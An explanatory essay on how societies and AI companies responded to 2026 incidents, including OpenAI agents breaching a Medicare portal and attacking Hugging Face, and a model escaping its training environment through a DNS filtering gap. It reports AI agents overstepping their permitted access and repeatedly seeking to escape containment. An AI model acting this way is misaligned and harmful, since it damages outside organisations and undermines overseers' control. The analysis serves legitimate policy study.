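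Yudkowsky and Soares use laboratory safety as their example of warnings that failed to bring correction. Experts had worried for years about leaks and research that makes viruses more dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that such work had caused COVID-19 and killed millions should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. Instead the research continued largely unrestricted, although the US government was moving to stop funding it. The argument over COVID-19's origin may have made it harder to agree on a ban. Governments could fight the disease without knowing its cause, but they would have had to ban the research on suspicion alone.

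Yudkowsky and Soares, who also want a halt, think AI companies are poorly equipped to learn even from a clear warning. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in January 1967, NASA's engineers, who understood every component of the spacecraft, found the probable causes and redesigned it. Six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out why it happened.

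Even the quicker successes might be too slow for AI. If the length of the tasks that Anthropic's models can reliably complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow 16-fold in the time it took to set up the pilots' reporting system.

### The case that societies adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more hopeful in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They argue that a new capability has little effect until people build products with it and organisations adapt their work to it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, such as in medicine, partly because regulators and insurers demand evidence. If they are right, harm arrives gradually enough for people to see it and respond.

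Some writers cite self-driving cars as an example of safety helping a company commercially. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and the company later sold its self-driving unit. Cruise lost its permit to run driverless taxis in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and its owner, General Motors, eventually stopped funding the service. Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding.

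Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put resilience first. They want defences where attacks land, such as email filters that stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. They oppose drastic measures to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because these would concentrate power and create single points of failure. People who want a halt reply that resilience works only if enough survives to recover, and that the first uncontrollable system might not leave enough.

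The incidents of 2026 count against the part of the argument that relies on slow adoption. Slow adoption protects people from AI that companies have not yet put to use, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face reached the outside world from an internal test, before any customer had adopted them.

The evidence on resilience is mixed. Hugging Face locked out the last of the agents. But two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered during tests did not notice until Anthropic told them, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

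### Incidents and responses in 2026

The table lists the year's main incidents and responses up to early December. The dates of the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email about it are in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| June | The US Commerce Department forces Anthropic to take two models offline | Binding order |
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare data portal | Incident |
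| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Incident |
| July–August | Anthropic reviews over 141,000 test runs and discloses three intrusions | Disclosure |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks | Voluntary change |
| 10 September | OpenAI reports the Medicare breach to the Australian government | Disclosure |
| 16 September | OpenAI discloses six more incidents | Disclosure |
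| 20 September | An OpenAI model gets out of a restricted training environment | Incident |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Voluntary change |
| 28 September | OpenAI delays the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Voluntary change |
| November | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a law for frontier AI companies | Proposal |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes offline training and a system that halts a model within 35 seconds | Voluntary change |
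| December | The EU plans formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI | Possible use of binding powers |
| 2027 | Australia expects to introduce an AI safety law | Proposal |

By the standards of the August checklist, these incidents were strong warnings in one respect: few people disputed that AI agents were responsible, because the companies mostly said so themselves. But hardly anyone outside the affected organisations felt an effect, and the incidents came to light in batches, often months after they happened. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI disclosed six at once on 16 September, it also announced a new process for reporting safety problems internally.

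### How the Medicare warning took 92 days

Documents released by the Australian parliament show where the time went. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates.

| Step | Date | Days since the last step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaches the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
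| The agency's cybersecurity team sees the email | 11 September | 1 |
| The team confirms the flaw | 15 September | 4 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 4 |

The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company discovered the breach only when it searched records of billions of training and evaluation runs.

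OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days. It took at most 54 days to notice the breach, since it may have found it before 12 August. If so, it waited more than 29 days to report it. It then wrote to an inbox for public tips, where nobody read the message for almost 36 hours.

A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. Under the five-day limit in the EU's Code of Practice, the email would have gone out by 17 August, 24 days sooner. But the five days would have started only once someone noticed the problem, which took up to 54 days.

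The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the risks of AI agents on 24 July, after the attack on Hugging Face. An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system five weeks earlier, but the government did not find out until seven weeks after the notice.

*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late report. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. Labor ministers were already considering an AI safety law, and according to Information Age, the breach gave them more reason to introduce one in 2027. A law that year would come at least six months after the breach, and companies might then get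 more time to comply.

### Did OpenAI fix the problem?

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to interrupt research and training and to devote computing power to new monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restarted them one by one. It later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

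A month later, a model escaped anyway. While trying to answer a research question, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used the gap to contact a chatbot outside the company (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) concludes that the earlier upgrades had proved insufficient.

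Detection had improved a great deal, however. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare breach, and it didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face for a week, according to an iTnews (2026) headline citing anonymous sources. In September, the alarm went off within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The September run may have been monitored more closely, so the comparison isn't exact, but faster detection is the clearest correction in the record.

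TechSpot reports that the model's automatic shutdown failed and that staff took about two and a half more hours to halt the run by hand. Under OpenAI's policy from August, staff were supposed to pause the activity after a top-priority alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert had top priority, the company missed its limit by about two hours.

In November OpenAI described stronger versions of both safeguards. Frontier training now runs without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. Research jobs can also stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In September the automatic part failed, and most of the delay came before anyone gave an order, so the new system would have helped only if its own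 automatic part had worked.

These repairs support half of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. OpenAI could trace the model's escape to a gap in one filter, as precisely as NASA traced the fire, and could close that gap. It understood much less about why the model kept looking for a way out. 北京商报 reports that the training already penalised this kind of escape. OpenAI abandoned that training run and planned a new one with more work on alignment (getting a model to do what people intend). This plan is close to the retraining that Yudkowsky and Soares criticise.

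### Promises, voluntary changes and binding rules

Most of the responses in the table were voluntary, and the companies that made them can reverse them. Some company statements were only promises or recommendations. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases, the kind of evidence-based argument used for nuclear plants, as an "aspirational north star".

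Companies can still make real changes voluntarily. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at its tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work and paused training it considered non-essential. Such steps take time and money, so they are better evidence of concern than a statement.

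But the pauses were short. OpenAI's two lasted about 25 days in total and covered only part of its work. By comparison, the length of tasks that Anthropic's models can handle takes four months to double, about five times as long. OpenAI's pauses were enough to repair some safeguards, which was their purpose, but they gave legislators hardly any extra time.

The only clearly binding action came in June, before the public knew of most of the incidents. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* reports that the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline, and that Mythos later returned in limited form with more safeguards. The US government can evidently act fast when it chooses to, but it has no mandatory national framework for AI companies, only a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days of early access to new models.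 Several bills are before Congress, including the Stop Rogue AI Act.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed binding rules before the attack on Hugging Face. It compared AI to aircraft and called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models, prompt reports of serious incidents, and government power to block a model's release. A power over releases would not have stopped the attack, because the main model involved was still internal. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also called for government power to block risky training, and proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

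Since 2 August, the European Commission has had binding powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. On 4 December, almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. An investigation is only the start of enforcement. Some lawyers also argue that the law exempts research, so it may not cover the tests that went wrong.

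### How a warning can backfire

A warning can increase the pressure to race. Suppose that when either of two rival companies pauses, both gain 2 units of safety, but a company that pauses alone loses 3 units of business to the other.

| | The other pauses | The other carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 4 | −1 |
| **Carry on** | 5 | 0 |

Each company does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so neither pauses and both get 0 instead of 4. A fine of 2 for carrying on would make pausing the better choice for each company, whether or not the other pauses.

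Real companies have more reasons to pause than this. OpenAI has paused alone twice, and agents that attack other organisations bring it investigations and bad publicity. But the August pause didn't spread to other companies. Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither company was stopping. OpenAI wrote of its slowdown in its own newsletter, "The point is not to stop progress."

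Agreement between companies could solve the problem, but competition law makes that risky. After Altman backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, the companies faced an antitrust lawsuit, which TechSpot says the call helped to trigger. A law requiring every company to pause would carry less of this risk, but it would bind only companies within its jurisdiction, and American politicians worry that Chinese developers would use the time to catch up.

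People can also get used to warnings. Mowshowitz wrote in the newsletter thezvi in July that "We have become numb to all this", because everyone now expects models to misbehave and responds only when the misbehavior causes a practical problem. *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, says that people often dismiss early warning signs in products as glitches.

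Familiarity could let serious harm build up unopposed. Suppose each incident is 50% worse than the last, and governments react only to one that is at least twice as bad as the one before. They would never react, even though the tenth incident would be 38 times as bad as the first.

A warning can also misdirect blame. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by invading Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. The debate over Hugging Face shows milder signs of this. *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment* (Komaitis, 2026) argues that talk of rogue AI risked missing the most important lesson. An expert quoted by Scimex, an Australian science news service, said the real story was "economics, geopolitics and governance", and pointed to OpenAI's planned stock-market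 listing and competition from China. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but each suggests a different remedy, and the disagreement makes the third of the five steps harder.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the company's own incidents as a reason to strengthen security standards and to give cyber defenders advanced AI, a lesson that the August checklist had predicted. Defenders probably do need it, since attackers will have it too. But OpenAI is still using the failure of its own agents to argue for more use of AI, which it sells.

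Public anger can also make companies less willing to report. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki only after Reuters reported it. A company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search. So a rise in disclosed incidents may mean that models are behaving worse or that developers are looking harder.

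### Agreeing on the response in advance

A fixed trigger would deal with some of these problems. In the example where each incident is 50% worse than the last, a rule to act at five times the harm of the first would take effect at the fifth incident, even if people had grown used to the incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes five severity levels for loss of control over AI. It places the most important boundary between levels 3 and 4, where people may start to lose the ability to reverse what has happened. By then a system might be hiding its actions and working against the safeguards.

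OpenAI's safety policy already had a trigger of this kind, a "Critical" level of hacking ability at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. On 7 August OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached that level, and it tightened monitoring. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached it and set out the safeguards for release. The trigger led to action within weeks, but OpenAI had written the policy, judged whether the model met the threshold and decided which safeguards were enough. It was also rewriting the policy at the time, because much of it dated from 2023.

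Regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft even if airlines want to keep flying it, but they don't always do so after the first warning. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing and the US regulator sent pilots new instructions and the aircraft kept flying. A second crash in March 2019 brought the death toll to 346, and within days regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. It didn't carry paying passengers in the United States again until December 2020, after the regulator had approved the repairs.
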